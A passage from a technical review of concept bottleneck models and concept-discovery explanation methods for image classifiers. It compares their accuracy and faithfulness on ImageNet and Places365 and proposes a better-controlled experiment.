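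*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and the projection learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Requiring a box removes many phrases that don't describe anything visible, such as "loud music".

The way Srivastava and colleagues label concepts could cause trouble with scenes. For each image, they give the detector only the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. If "television" is on the list for living rooms but not for bedrooms, a television in a bedroom counts as absent. For the concept "television", the projection may then learn to recognise living rooms instead of televisions. Object classes share fewer concepts, so the problem is probably smaller on ImageNet.

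*Concepts from Representations* (2026) reverses the order by extracting concepts from the encoder's activations first and then having a multimodal language model name and score them. This avoids concepts that the encoder doesn't represent, but the names can still be wrong.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and Places365

Oikarinen and colleagues tested both datasets with the same encoder, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

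| Model | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | 76.13% | 48.56% |
| no concepts, sparse final layer | 74.35% | 38.46% |
| label-free bottleneck, dense final layer | 74.09% | 48.25% |
| label-free bottleneck, sparse final layer | 71.95% | 43.68% |

The sparse layers use 25 to 35 concepts or activations per class. With a sparse layer, the bottleneck loses 4.2 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 4.9 on Places365, which is about 5% and 10% of the unrestricted accuracy. Almost all of the loss on Places365 comes from making the final layer sparse, compared with about half on ImageNet. Scenes may need more concepts per class, and the encoder's activations may also suit scenes poorly because it learned from objects. Even without concepts, a sparse layer lowers accuracy by 10.1 points on Places365 and 1.8 on ImageNet. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a bottleneck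 would lose with a network trained on scenes.

Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM reached 73.15% accuracy on ImageNet and LF-CBM reached 60.30%. They list no unrestricted baseline, but they also used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so its 76.13% accuracy is the natural comparison. At the same NEC, VLG-CBM beat LF-CBM by at least 4.27 points on every dataset they tested, including Places365.

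These comparisons are valid only when the models use the same encoder. With a CLIP encoder, VLG-CBM's ImageNet accuracy at the same NEC was 59.74%, more than 13 points lower. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test PCBM on ImageNet or Places365, so their paper has no results to compare with the others.

Similar accuracies, like completeness scores, don't show that two models make the same decisions. On Places365, the accuracies of the sparse bottleneck and the unrestricted model add up to less than 100%, so in principle the two could be right about entirely different photographs.

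### Why accuracy says little about the concepts

A bottleneck can predict the right class from the wrong concepts. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measured class and concept accuracy for bottlenecks that take their concept scores from CLIP. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, class accuracy was 75.84%, but concept accuracy was only 24.43%. On a dataset of animals, the figures were 90.14% and 49.02%.

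Even random concepts can work well. Suppose the original logit is 3a₁ + a₂. Replace the two activations with two arbitrary scores, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, and call them "bed" and "lamp". Since

3a₁ + a₂ = 2(a₁ + a₂) + 1(a₁ − a₂)

a final layer with the weights 2 and 1 restores the logit exactly. The explanation would attribute two parts of the decision to the bed and one to the lamp, although the names mean nothing.

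Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. If the encoder produces *d* activations and the bottleneck has *k* random concepts, the expected squared error in reproducing a logit with the class weights *w* is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if *k* is smaller than *d*, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The label-free bottleneck for Places365 has 2,202 concepts, more than ResNet-50's 2,048 activations. Random concepts in the same number would therefore be enough to reproduce the unrestricted model, so the 48.25% of the dense version is no evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

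Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that far fewer random concepts may be enough, because activations tend to vary in many fewer than *d* independent ways. In the simplest case, they all lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions. Then *m* random concepts almost certainly determine an activation's position in the subspace, so the final layer can recover the activations and apply the original weights. If 2,048 activations varied in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would be enough.

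For curved surfaces, they rely on a theorem about random projections, which shows that the number of concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to *m* but only logarithmically with *d*. The final layer may then have to be non-linear to recover the class. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with random concepts approached the accuracy of the unrestricted model as the number of concepts grew, and real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

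A sparse final layer makes it harder for random concepts to reach high accuracy, because it can't combine hundreds of their scores. With an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues' random bottleneck fell to 41.49% on ImageNet and 17.57% on Places365. It still reached 68.91% on CUB, well above LF-CBM's 53.51%. A small accuracy loss is better evidence at a low NEC than with a dense layer, but it still needs to be compared with a random baseline.

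Showing only the top five concepts of a model trained with more is no substitute for a low NEC. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class in LF-CBM's CUB model, 49% of its decisions changed.

### Testing the projection directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness differently from most of the literature on explaining existing classifiers. They call a concept projection faithful if its expected error against the true concepts is as small as possible on the task's images. For yes-or-no concepts, this means the score for "bed" equals the probability that the image contains a bed. The definition doesn't cover whether the final layer uses the score, or whether the original classifier did.

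They tested this on Elements, a set of artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained the encoder on images with several objects and used the bottleneck to classify single objects into 36 classes. For each projection, they trained a final layer as usual and also tried a fixed layer, which applies the correct rule from concepts to classes and so can't compensate for wrong concepts.

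| Training labels for the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| true, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| true, several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| true, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| true, task images, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
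| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (LF-CBM) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained layer's accuracy is almost perfect in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the projections. With the fixed layer, VLG-CBM is barely more accurate than guessing, which would give 0.03.

Concept accuracy can mislead too. VLG-CBM scores 0.85 on it, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image and the detector rarely found the ones that were present. If the classes combined three shapes, three colours and four textures, each image would have three of the ten concepts, and a projection that never predicted a concept would be right 70% of the time. The detector, Grounding DINO, was trained on natural photographs, so geometric shapes on a white background are a hard test for it, and it may do much better on images of rooms.

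Schmalwasser and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each concept vector with the one learned from true labels. This measure is unreliable because two nearly perpendicular vectors can detect the same concept, as with the TCAV vectors for ADE20K and Pascal. With 25% of the labels flipped, the cosine similarity was 0.02, although concept accuracy was 0.98.

Even when the projection is faithful, the final layer can use more information from the scores than whether each concept is present. The projection trained on true labels from the task images made no errors, but with a trained final layer, a measure of this information leakage was still 0.56, where 0 means no leakage.

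### Concepts learned from other images

For a projection trained on an auxiliary dataset, such as Broden, Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on task images ≤ error on auxiliary images + ½D + Ω + λ*

The first term on the right is the usual test error on the auxiliary dataset. A "bed" detector that is wrong on 5% of the auxiliary images contributes 0.05.

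*D* measures how much the encoder's activations differ between the two collections. In theory it depends on how much the disagreement between pairs of possible concept detectors changes from one collection to the other. In practice the researchers train a linear classifier to tell auxiliary images from task images by their activations. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction *e* of the images, they estimate *D* as 2(1 − 2*e*). At *e* = 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance and *D* is 0. At *e* = 0.1, *D* is 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the bound.

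The term Ω accounts for the limited number of images. It shrinks with more images and grows with the flexibility of the projection and the confidence required. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single projection can achieve on the two collections.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ* as negligible because they assume covariate shift, where the images differ but "bed" means the same thing in both collections. This assumption isn't quite enough, because a shared meaning guarantees that some rule is right for both collections, but not that a linear projection of these activations can express it. The assumption also doesn't always hold. For example, ADE20K and Pascal use different names for some of the same objects.

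#### How well the measure works

Across pairs of Elements datasets, the correlation between estimated *D* and the actual change in error was above 0.9. In the same test with CUB and Broden, where names such as "bill" and "beak" were matched, the correlation was above 0.85. *D* is useful because it needs no concept labels on the task images.

The CUB result is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison covers only two datasets, so two of its four pairings match a dataset with itself. The researchers also took each concept's positive examples from one dataset and its negative examples from the other. A "beak" detector could do well on this training data by recognising which dataset a photograph came from, and it would then fail on the birds. PCBM normally takes both kinds of example from the same dataset, so this test may exaggerate the damage.

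### Errors that follow a pattern

Labels from CLIP or a detector avoid the change of images, since they describe the task's own photographs, but they contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Write *t* for the true label of a concept, *u* for the label from the vision-language model and *p* for the score that the projection learns. Training on *u* stops when the average of (p − u)a is zero for every activation *a*. With the true labels, the corresponding average would be

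average of (p − t)a = average of (p − u)a + average of (u − t)a

The first term on the right is zero, so only the second remains. The projection is also the best one for the true labels only if the product of the labelling error, u − t, and each activation averages to zero. This holds if the labels are perfect or if their errors are unrelated to anything the encoder represents.

One of their examples is a labeller that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. In a set of 1,000 outdoor photographs, where 600 show sky and 300 of those also show clouds, this labeller would make 300 mistakes about clouds, all on images of clear sky. Flipping 30% of the cloud labels at random would produce about as many mistakes, but 70% of the cloudy images and only 30% of the others would then have the label "clouds", so the projection could still learn the difference. With the systematic labels, it learns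 to detect sky instead of clouds.

Random flips don't strictly meet the condition either. A flip turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so the direction of the error depends on the true label. With 25% of the labels flipped, the ideal score is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. These scores no longer equal the true probabilities, but a cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answers, which explains the 0.98 in the Elements test, so in practice the condition is stricter than a user needs.

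#### Two measures of labelling error

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose reporting the average size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the activations. The projection is unfaithful only if both are large. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with activations on Elements and on the first 50 concepts of CUB, while random label flips did not. Both measures require true labels for at least a sample of the task images.

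The correlation is a poor way to choose between labellers. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and the researchers name Grounding DINO as the best choice by this criterion. But with the fixed layer, the bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels had by far the lowest class accuracy (0.04), and the one trained on DINOv3's labels had the highest. The differences in correlation are tiny, and an average over concepts doesn't show when a labeller is perfect on a few concepts and useless on the rest.

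### From close-up objects to whole rooms

None of these tests used a scene dataset, so we can only infer what they imply for scenes. Suppose someone trains a "bed" detector on close-up photographs, like the Pascal images of people and animals asleep, and uses it in a bottleneck for Places365. Suppose also that the detector is wrong on 5% of the close-ups. A simple classifier could probably tell close-ups from views of whole rooms with about 2% error, which gives *D* = 1.92. Even without the last two terms, the bound is 0.05 + 0.96 = 1.01.

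The error of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The detector may still work, because the two collections may differ in ways unrelated to beds.

There is reason to expect trouble, however, because many encoders average over the activation grid. If a bed fills 25 of the 49 cells in a close-up and 5 in a view of the room, and each cell it fills contributes equally, the average falls from 0.51 to 0.10. A cut-off of 0.3, chosen on close-ups, would miss the bed in the room even if the concept vector pointed in exactly the right direction. A similar problem may explain the Elements projection that had a concept accuracy of only 0.70 even though its vector had a cosine of 0.97 with the correct one.

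Training the final layer on Places365 would hide a weak "bed" score, because the layer can give that score a larger weight. It would also hide a vector that partly responds to blankets and fur, because its score may still help separate bedrooms from kitchens.

The fixed-layer test is hard to repeat on scenes because no exact rule determines from a list of objects whether a scene is a bedroom. The projection can still be checked directly by labeling the concepts in a few hundred Places365 images and measuring its true and false positive rates for each concept. Adding some room views to the training images for "bed" should also help, since the projection would then be trained on beds at the size they have in scenes.

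## Comparing faithfulness on objects and on scenes

Akash and colleagues made the most direct comparison of explanations on objects and on scenes. They ran their own method, LAD, alongside FACE, CRAFT and ICE on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, both with publicly available weights. They explained 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 364 of the 365 scene classes, leaving out one that the network never classified correctly. All four methods used the same images and the same number of concepts per class.

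### Four methods on ImageNet and Places365

In the table, agreement is the share of images whose top class stays the same when a method's reconstruction replaces the activations. Higher is better for all three measures.

| Measure | Method | ImageNet | Places365 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | LAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | FACE | 0.998 | 0.994 | −0.004 |
| | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.947 | −0.029 |
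| | ICE | 0.997 | 0.995 | −0.002 |
| C-Ins | LAD | 0.973 | 0.972 | −0.001 |
| | FACE | 0.952 | 0.925 | −0.027 |
| | CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.868 | −0.050 |
| | ICE | 0.907 | 0.887 | −0.020 |
| C-Del | LAD | 0.902 | 0.880 | −0.022 |
| | FACE | 0.939 | 0.919 | −0.020 |
| | CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.828 | +0.020 |
| | ICE | 0.545 | 0.631 | +0.086 |

Most of the changes from ImageNet to Places365 are small. On C-Del, the order is FACE, LAD, CRAFT, ICE on both datasets, and FACE's lead over LAD is almost the same (0.037 and 0.039). On C-Ins, LAD and FACE stay first and second, while CRAFT and ICE swap places.

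C-Ins scores can be converted into the number of concepts needed to restore a prediction. By the formula of Bhusal and colleagues, C-Ins with 25 concepts reaches its maximum of 0.98 when the first concept restores every prediction, and each further concept needed lowers it by 0.04. Akash and colleagues seem to use the same formula, since all four methods scored exactly 0.980 on their photographs of the retina. If restored predictions don't change again, LAD needs an average of about 1.2 concepts on both ImageNet and Places365, while FACE needs 1.7 on ImageNet and 2.4 on Places365.

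Deletion works similarly, with steps of about 0.038. With FACE, the prediction changes after removing about 1.6 concepts on ImageNet and 2.1 on Places365. The corresponding numbers are about 2.5 and 3.1 for LAD, and 11.8 and 9.6 for ICE.

A single LAD concept is usually enough to restore a scene prediction, even though a room contains many objects. LAD fits all 25 vectors for "bedroom" to bedroom images, so any one of them may be enough for the head to predict "bedroom". In that case, we could learn little about LAD's individual concepts from its steady C-Ins.

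#### Why CRAFT and ICE change places

CRAFT's reconstruction changes the top class for 2.4% of the ImageNet images and 5.3% of the scenes. Restoring all 25 concepts only recovers the reconstruction, so these images count as failures at every step of C-Ins. Dividing C-Ins by agreement roughly removes this effect if the test used only images the network had classified correctly. The test excluded the class with 0% accuracy, which suggests that it used only such images.

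After the division, CRAFT scores 0.941 on ImageNet and 0.917 on Places365, and ICE scores 0.910 and 0.891. CRAFT is now ahead on both datasets, and all four methods rank in the same order on each. About half of CRAFT's fall in C-Ins therefore comes from its poorer reconstructions of scenes. CRAFT's importance ranking may have carried over better than the raw scores suggest, but its users still rely on reconstructions that change the classifier's answer for one scene in 19.

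#### Lower insertion, higher deletion

CRAFT and ICE have a lower C-Ins on scenes than on objects, which suggests that they are less faithful on scenes, but also a higher C-Del, which suggests the opposite. Both scores can change in this way without any change in the explanation if the classifier's top class has a narrower lead over the other classes.

Suppose five concepts contribute 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 to a class's logit, and the explanation ranks them correctly. The classifier predicts the class if its logit exceeds that of a rival class, which stays fixed at 3.5 on an easy image and 6.5 on a hard one.

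| Image | Concepts to restore the class | C-Ins | Concepts to remove the class | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy, rival at 3.5 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 |
| hard, rival at 6.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |

The prediction on the hard image is easier to overturn and harder to restore. Scene classifiers often have to choose between similar classes, such as "living room" and "bedroom", so this could explain the results of CRAFT and ICE. ICE's rise of 0.086, the largest change in C-Ins or C-Del, is therefore not good evidence that ICE explains scenes better than objects.

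LAD and FACE score slightly lower on both measures. Spreading evidence over more concepts lowers both scores, so the two datasets could differ in both ways.

### Evidence from COCO and CelebA

Bhusal and colleagues had earlier compared FACE, CRAFT and ICE on ImageNet, COCO and CelebA. None of these is a scene dataset. COCO comes closest, because its everyday photographs often contain several objects, but the five classes they tested are all objects: hot dog, teddy bear, train, umbrella and zebra. CelebA consists of portraits, which they sorted into the classes black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat.

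The results are for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs. KL is the divergence between the original and reconstructed probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Measure | ImageNet | COCO | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | KL | 0.359 | 0.596 | 0.212 |
| | C-Ins | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| | C-Del | 0.484 | 0.632 | 0.365 |
| CRAFT | KL | 0.240 | 0.600 | 0.110 |
| | C-Ins | 0.932 | 0.861 | 0.953 |
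| | C-Del | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| FACE | KL | 0.220 | 0.458 | 0.021 |
| | C-Ins | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| | C-Del | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.635 |

CRAFT did worse on COCO than on ImageNet by every measure, while FACE's C-Ins and C-Del changed by 0.003 or less. The pattern was similar with MobileNetV2, a smaller network. CRAFT's C-Ins fell from 0.886 to 0.764 and its KL rose from 0.400 to 0.793, while FACE's C-Ins was 0.974 on both datasets and its C-Del rose from 0.882 to 0.905. Because the results were similar for both networks, this is firmer evidence than the comparison between ImageNet and Places365, although it is about cluttered images rather than classes of places.

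FACE is less stable than its C-Ins and C-Del scores suggest, because with ResNet-34 its KL more than doubles from ImageNet to scenes. Both scores measure only whether the top class stays the same, so they miss changes in the other probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the scene KL of 0.458 guarantees that the top class stays the same only if its probability exceeds the second-highest by at least 0.96, compared with 0.66 on ImageNet. For scenes with several plausible labels, a user who checked only C-Ins and C-Del could miss most of the loss of faithfulness.

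ICE has a lower C-Ins and a higher C-Del on COCO, as it does on Places365. ACE, which Bhusal and colleagues tested separately, shows the same pattern, with C-Ins falling from 0.691 to 0.502 and C-Del rising from 0.510 to 0.577. The narrower leads that could explain the result on scenes may therefore also occur in cluttered photographs of objects.

The ranking of CRAFT and ICE on C-Ins also reverses between ImageNet and COCO, but their scores varied a lot between runs, and neither gap is much larger than chance would produce. With MobileNetV2, ICE scores higher than CRAFT even on ImageNet, 0.916 to 0.886. The order of these two methods seems unstable in general, so a reversal on Places365 is weak evidence about scenes in particular.

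#### The effect of having few classes

FACE's C-Del falls to 0.635 on CelebA. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a classifier with only four classes may rely on fewer features, so removing concepts doesn't fully disrupt its predictions. The way the score is calculated could also explain the drop. Once every concept is removed, a linear head has only its constants left, so it predicts the same class for every image. That prediction is correct for one of the four classes, so accuracy on that class may hardly fall.

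If it doesn't fall, the highest possible average C-Del is three quarters of 0.96, or 0.72. FACE reaches 88% of this maximum on CelebA and 93% of the usual maximum on ImageNet, so most of the apparent drop could come from the number of classes. With hundreds of classes the effect is negligible, but a classifier that only separates indoor from outdoor scenes would have a maximum of about 0.48.

### Retuning the KL weight

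FACE's results also depend on λ, the weight of the KL term. On ImageNet and COCO, C-Ins and C-Del fell sharply when λ exceeded about 1,000, while on CelebA they kept improving up to about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of classes.

Their results for single classes show that this can't be the whole explanation. With the same network and 1,000 outputs, "English springer", "French horn" and "parachute" remained stable even at extreme weights, while "cassette", "chainsaw" and "church" deteriorated at weights above 1,000. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the stable classes may be well separated from the others in the activations. If so, rooms that look alike might need more careful tuning than most objects. The church is the only place among the ten ImageNet classes, but its sensitivity is weak evidence about scenes because the cassette and the chainsaw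 were just as sensitive.

The scale of the activations also matters, because λ weights the KL relative to a squared error whose size differs between networks. In the ImageNet experiments, FACE had a mean squared error of 0.497 for ResNet-34 and 0.180 for MobileNetV2, while the KL was practically the same. The same λ therefore gives the KL term almost three times as much relative weight in MobileNetV2 as in ResNet-34. A λ copied from an ImageNet ResNet-34 to a Places365 ResNet-50 may have a different effect even if the two datasets need the same balance between the terms.

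At λ = 10⁻⁵, the KL term probably has no effect on ImageNet. Even if the squared error is averaged over all activations, it contributes about 0.25 to the objective, while the KL term contributes 0.000003. The algorithm stops when the total changes by less than 0.001 between steps, a threshold more than 300 times the KL term. This would explain why the KL in the sweep was the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻²⁵. The main comparison may not have used 10⁻⁵, though, since its KL of 0.220 is lower than at any weight listed in the sweep. The best value may lie between 10⁻⁵ and 0.1, where the sweep lists no weights.

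#### What a tuned result shows

If FACE still scores well on Places365 when a user keeps the ImageNet weight, the setting has carried over. If the user searches for a new weight first, a good score shows only that some setting works on scenes, which may be enough for a user with time to tune the method.

Searching for the best weight can also inflate C-Del. Bhusal and colleagues tried weights from 10⁻²⁵ to 10²⁰ and chose the best for each dataset. Suppose ten weights are equally good, and the C-Del of each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.011, as FACE's did between runs on ImageNet. The highest of the ten will be about 0.017 above their true value on average, which is nearly as large as the differences of about 0.02 between ImageNet and Places365 for LAD and FACE. Choosing the weight on one set of images and measuring C-Del on another would prevent this.

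Akash and colleagues don't report the weight they used for FACE on Places365. If they reused the ImageNet weight, tuning it for Places365 might eliminate FACE's 0.027 drop in C-Ins. If they did tune it, the drop might have been larger without tuning. LAD has no such weight, but it has other settings, such as its vocabulary filters, and its prompt was written for ImageNet.

### What else changed with the dataset

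Akash and colleagues changed the network along with the dataset, so their results can't show which of the two caused a difference. Their supplement helps to judge how much the network matters, because it repeats the ImageNet test on four others. Together with the ResNet-34 from the main test, these are the scores for the three methods they ran on all five:

| ImageNet network | LAD C-Ins | FACE C-Ins | CRAFT C-Ins | LAD C-Del | FACE C-Del | CRAFT C-Del |
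|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.867 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 0.861 |
| RegNetY-8GF | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.962 | 0.813 | 0.805 | 0.946 | 0.781 | 0.804 |

LAD's C-Del varies by 0.086 between networks on ImageNet alone, about four times as much as it changed between the ImageNet and Places365 tests. FACE does better than LAD on C-Del for three of the networks and worse for the other two. The stable order in the main comparison might therefore not have held with a different network.

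ResNet-34 is also an awkward reference for a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. It is shallower and passes only 512 activations to the head instead of 2,048. ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50 are closer relatives, with 2,048 activations each. Using them as the ImageNet reference changes the result considerably:

| Change from ImageNet to Places365 | from ResNet-34 | from ResNet-152 | from ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
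| LAD, C-Ins | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| FACE, C-Ins | −0.027 | −0.050 | −0.049 |
| CRAFT, C-Ins | −0.050 | −0.103 | −0.095 |
| LAD, C-Del | −0.022 | −0.034 | +0.013 |
| FACE, C-Del | −0.020 | −0.033 | −0.042 |
| CRAFT, C-Del | +0.020 | −0.039 | −0.033 |

Using either of these networks as the reference roughly doubles the falls in C-Ins for FACE and CRAFT, and turns CRAFT's rise in C-Del into a fall. LAD's C-Ins hardly changes whichever network it is compared with. The correction is rough because neither network is a ResNet-50, but it suggests that the main comparison may understate how much FACE and CRAFT lose on scenes.

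Places365 differs from ImageNet in the amount of training data as well as its content. It has almost 5,000 training images per class, about four times as many. A network trained on more varied examples of a class may represent that class differently, whether it is a scene or an object.

#### Which classes, and which images

The choice of classes affects the scores too. Both papers tested a ResNet-34 on ImageNet with 25 concepts, but Bhusal and colleagues used 10 classes and Akash and colleagues used 500.

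| Method | C-Ins, 10 classes | C-Ins, 500 classes | C-Del, 10 classes | C-Del, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.752 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.484 | 0.545 |

FACE's C-Del is 0.048 higher on the larger set, more than twice the difference between ImageNet and Places365 in the main comparison. The other two methods rise by similar amounts, so the cause is probably something they share, most obviously the classes, and not FACE's settings. The ten classes in the smaller set include a church, a garbage truck, a parachute and a tench (a fish), which a network will seldom confuse, whereas 500 classes are bound to include some that look alike. If the top class leads the others by less, C-Del should rise and C-Ins should fall, as they do for all three methods. The two papers may also have used different images or code,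 so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the classes.

The same reasoning applies to the classifier's accuracy, which Akash and colleagues don't report for either dataset. Good networks typically classify over 70% of ImageNet images correctly but only about 55% of scenes. If they kept only correctly classified images, they left out a larger share of the scenes, probably those most easily confused with another class. This would make the two datasets look more alike than they are.

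#### Runs, classes and authors

Akash and colleagues give one number for each method and dataset, without repeated runs or per-class scores. Bhusal and colleagues averaged five runs and plotted some results by class. The LAD paper gives the spread between classes for one network, MobileNetV3-Large, where the standard deviation of C-Del was 0.25 for CRAFT and 0.22 for FACE. With that much spread, an average of 0.8 must include some classes whose explanations scored badly. A user who cares about hospital rooms or railway stations can't tell from the average whether those classes are among them.

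The two papers share an author, Dipkamal Bhusal, who is the first author of FACE (NeurIPS 2025) and the second author of LAD. This probably makes the FACE results in the LAD paper more reliable, since someone who knew the method well was involved. But it also means the agreement between the papers isn't an independent replication, and any weakness in C-Ins and C-Del affects both.

Other researchers have used both datasets to answer different questions. Oikarinen and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues trained concept bottlenecks on each, so their results concern new classifiers. Gurkan and colleagues used one list of objects to explain both object and scene classifiers, which tests a vocabulary more than a method for discovering concepts.

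### Rankings on other kinds of image

C-Del rankings may be less dependable than their stability between ImageNet and Places365 suggests. On retinal photographs, Akash and colleagues found that LAD had the highest C-Del, 0.954, followed by FACE at 0.863, CRAFT at 0.850 and ICE at 0.455. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD scored 0.418, CRAFT 0.366 and FACE 0.254. FACE had the best C-Del of the four methods on ImageNet and Places365, but the worst of the three they tested on skin lesions.

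They explain LAD's lead on retinal images by the fact that signs of disease appear in small, distinct areas, which match LAD's named concepts. If this is right, LAD should have trouble on scenes, where the evidence covers whole rooms, and it does fall behind FACE there. However, it falls behind by the same amount on ImageNet, which wouldn't be expected if the spread of the evidence in the image determined how well LAD does.

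Using a different measure, Kumar and Ahuja found that CRAFT's explanations gave the right class for 90.6% of object images but the right answer for only 19.6% of face attributes, where guessing would give about 50%. MCD's score fell only from 99.4% to 96.6%. Here too the network changed with the dataset, from a ResNet-50 to a MobileNetV2, which may explain some of the difference.

### A cleaner test

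A better experiment would change only the kind of dataset. Researchers would train the same architecture, such as ResNet-50, from random weights on each dataset with the same procedure. To match the amount of data and the size of the classification head, they could use 365 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and all 365 scene classes, and limit both to about 1,280 training images per class. They should repeat the experiment with a second architecture, since the results on ImageNet alone show how much a score can depend on the network.

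These networks would be less accurate than the public ones, so the researchers should also test a public ResNet-50 for each dataset. Comparing the matched pair would show whether the kind of dataset affects faithfulness, and the public pair would show how faithful the explanations are for classifiers that people use.

Training alone can't remove the difference in accuracy, because rooms are harder to tell apart than most objects. The researchers should therefore explain the images that the classifier assigns to each class and report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. They should also group images by the margin between the top two class scores and compare objects with scenes within each group. If the differences disappear, small margins caused them. ImageNet's many dog breeds offer another check, because they are objects that are hard to tell apart. If explanations of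 dog breeds get faithfulness scores similar to those of rooms, the cause is probably the similarity of the classes rather than anything specific to scenes.

#### Fixing the settings

The researchers would choose the number of concepts, the crop size and the KL weight on a separate set of ImageNet classes before looking at any scenes. Defining the KL weight relative to the initial reconstruction error would give it a similar meaning in both networks. They would run each method on scenes with these settings, then tune it on reserved scene classes and run it again on the rest. The first score would show whether the settings carry over, and the difference between the two scores would show how much tuning improves the result.

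Comparing methods at a single number of concepts isn't enough, though, because their ranking can depend on that number. On objects, Kumar and Ahuja found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Scenes may need more concepts than objects, so a comparison at 5, 10, 25 and 50 concepts would be more informative than one at 25 alone.

#### Controls with random concepts

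Each method also needs a random baseline on each dataset. Kumar and Ahuja made random concept vectors by drawing every entry from a normal distribution, and random importances by drawing numbers between 0 and 1. For methods based on NMF, one would have to drop the minus signs from the vectors. For a harder control, the concept vectors would be the activations of 25 random image regions from the same class. If these restored the bedroom prediction as quickly as LAD's concepts do, LAD's high C-Ins would not be evidence that it chooses its concepts well.

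The controls can't be run on ImageNet alone. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random concepts preserve more of the classifier's information when its activations vary in fewer independent ways, and this number may differ between an object network and a scene network. Suppose a method has a C-Del of 0.90 on both datasets, while random concepts score 0.30 on objects and 0.70 on scenes. One can express the method's score as a share of the distance from the random score to the maximum of 0.96:

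objects: (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.96 − 0.30) = 0.91

scenes: (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.96 − 0.70) = 0.77

The raw scores suggest that nothing changed, but the method's advantage over random concepts is smaller on scenes.

#### A surrogate beside deletion

C-Ins and C-Del should not be the only measures of faithfulness, because on COCO, FACE maintained its scores on both even though its probabilities shifted. Kumar and Ahuja's SURF would detect such shifts, as well as errors in the concept importances.

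Since SURF penalises methods that find concepts separately for each class, the researchers should also reconstruct bedroom images from the bedroom concepts alone and compute the head's logits for all the likely classes. This would show whether the explanation accounts for the choice of "bedroom" over "living room".

#### Intervals and a rule

Researchers should report every score with the results for each class and an interval that reflects the variation between classes. They should repeat each run about five times with new random starts and, for LAD, new vocabularies from the language model. To compare two methods, they should take the difference between their scores within each class and average those differences, so that a hard class counts equally against both.

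Researchers also need to decide beforehand what counts as transfer. One reasonable rule is to set a tolerance, such as 0.05, and compare it with the 95% interval for the change in score between datasets. The score has carried over if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, and it hasn't if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive. A separate rule for rankings could require one method to beat another on both datasets, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero each time.

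The tolerance can't be much smaller. With 365 classes in each dataset and a standard deviation of 0.15 between classes, the interval extends about 0.022 to either side, so a tolerance of 0.02 could never be met.

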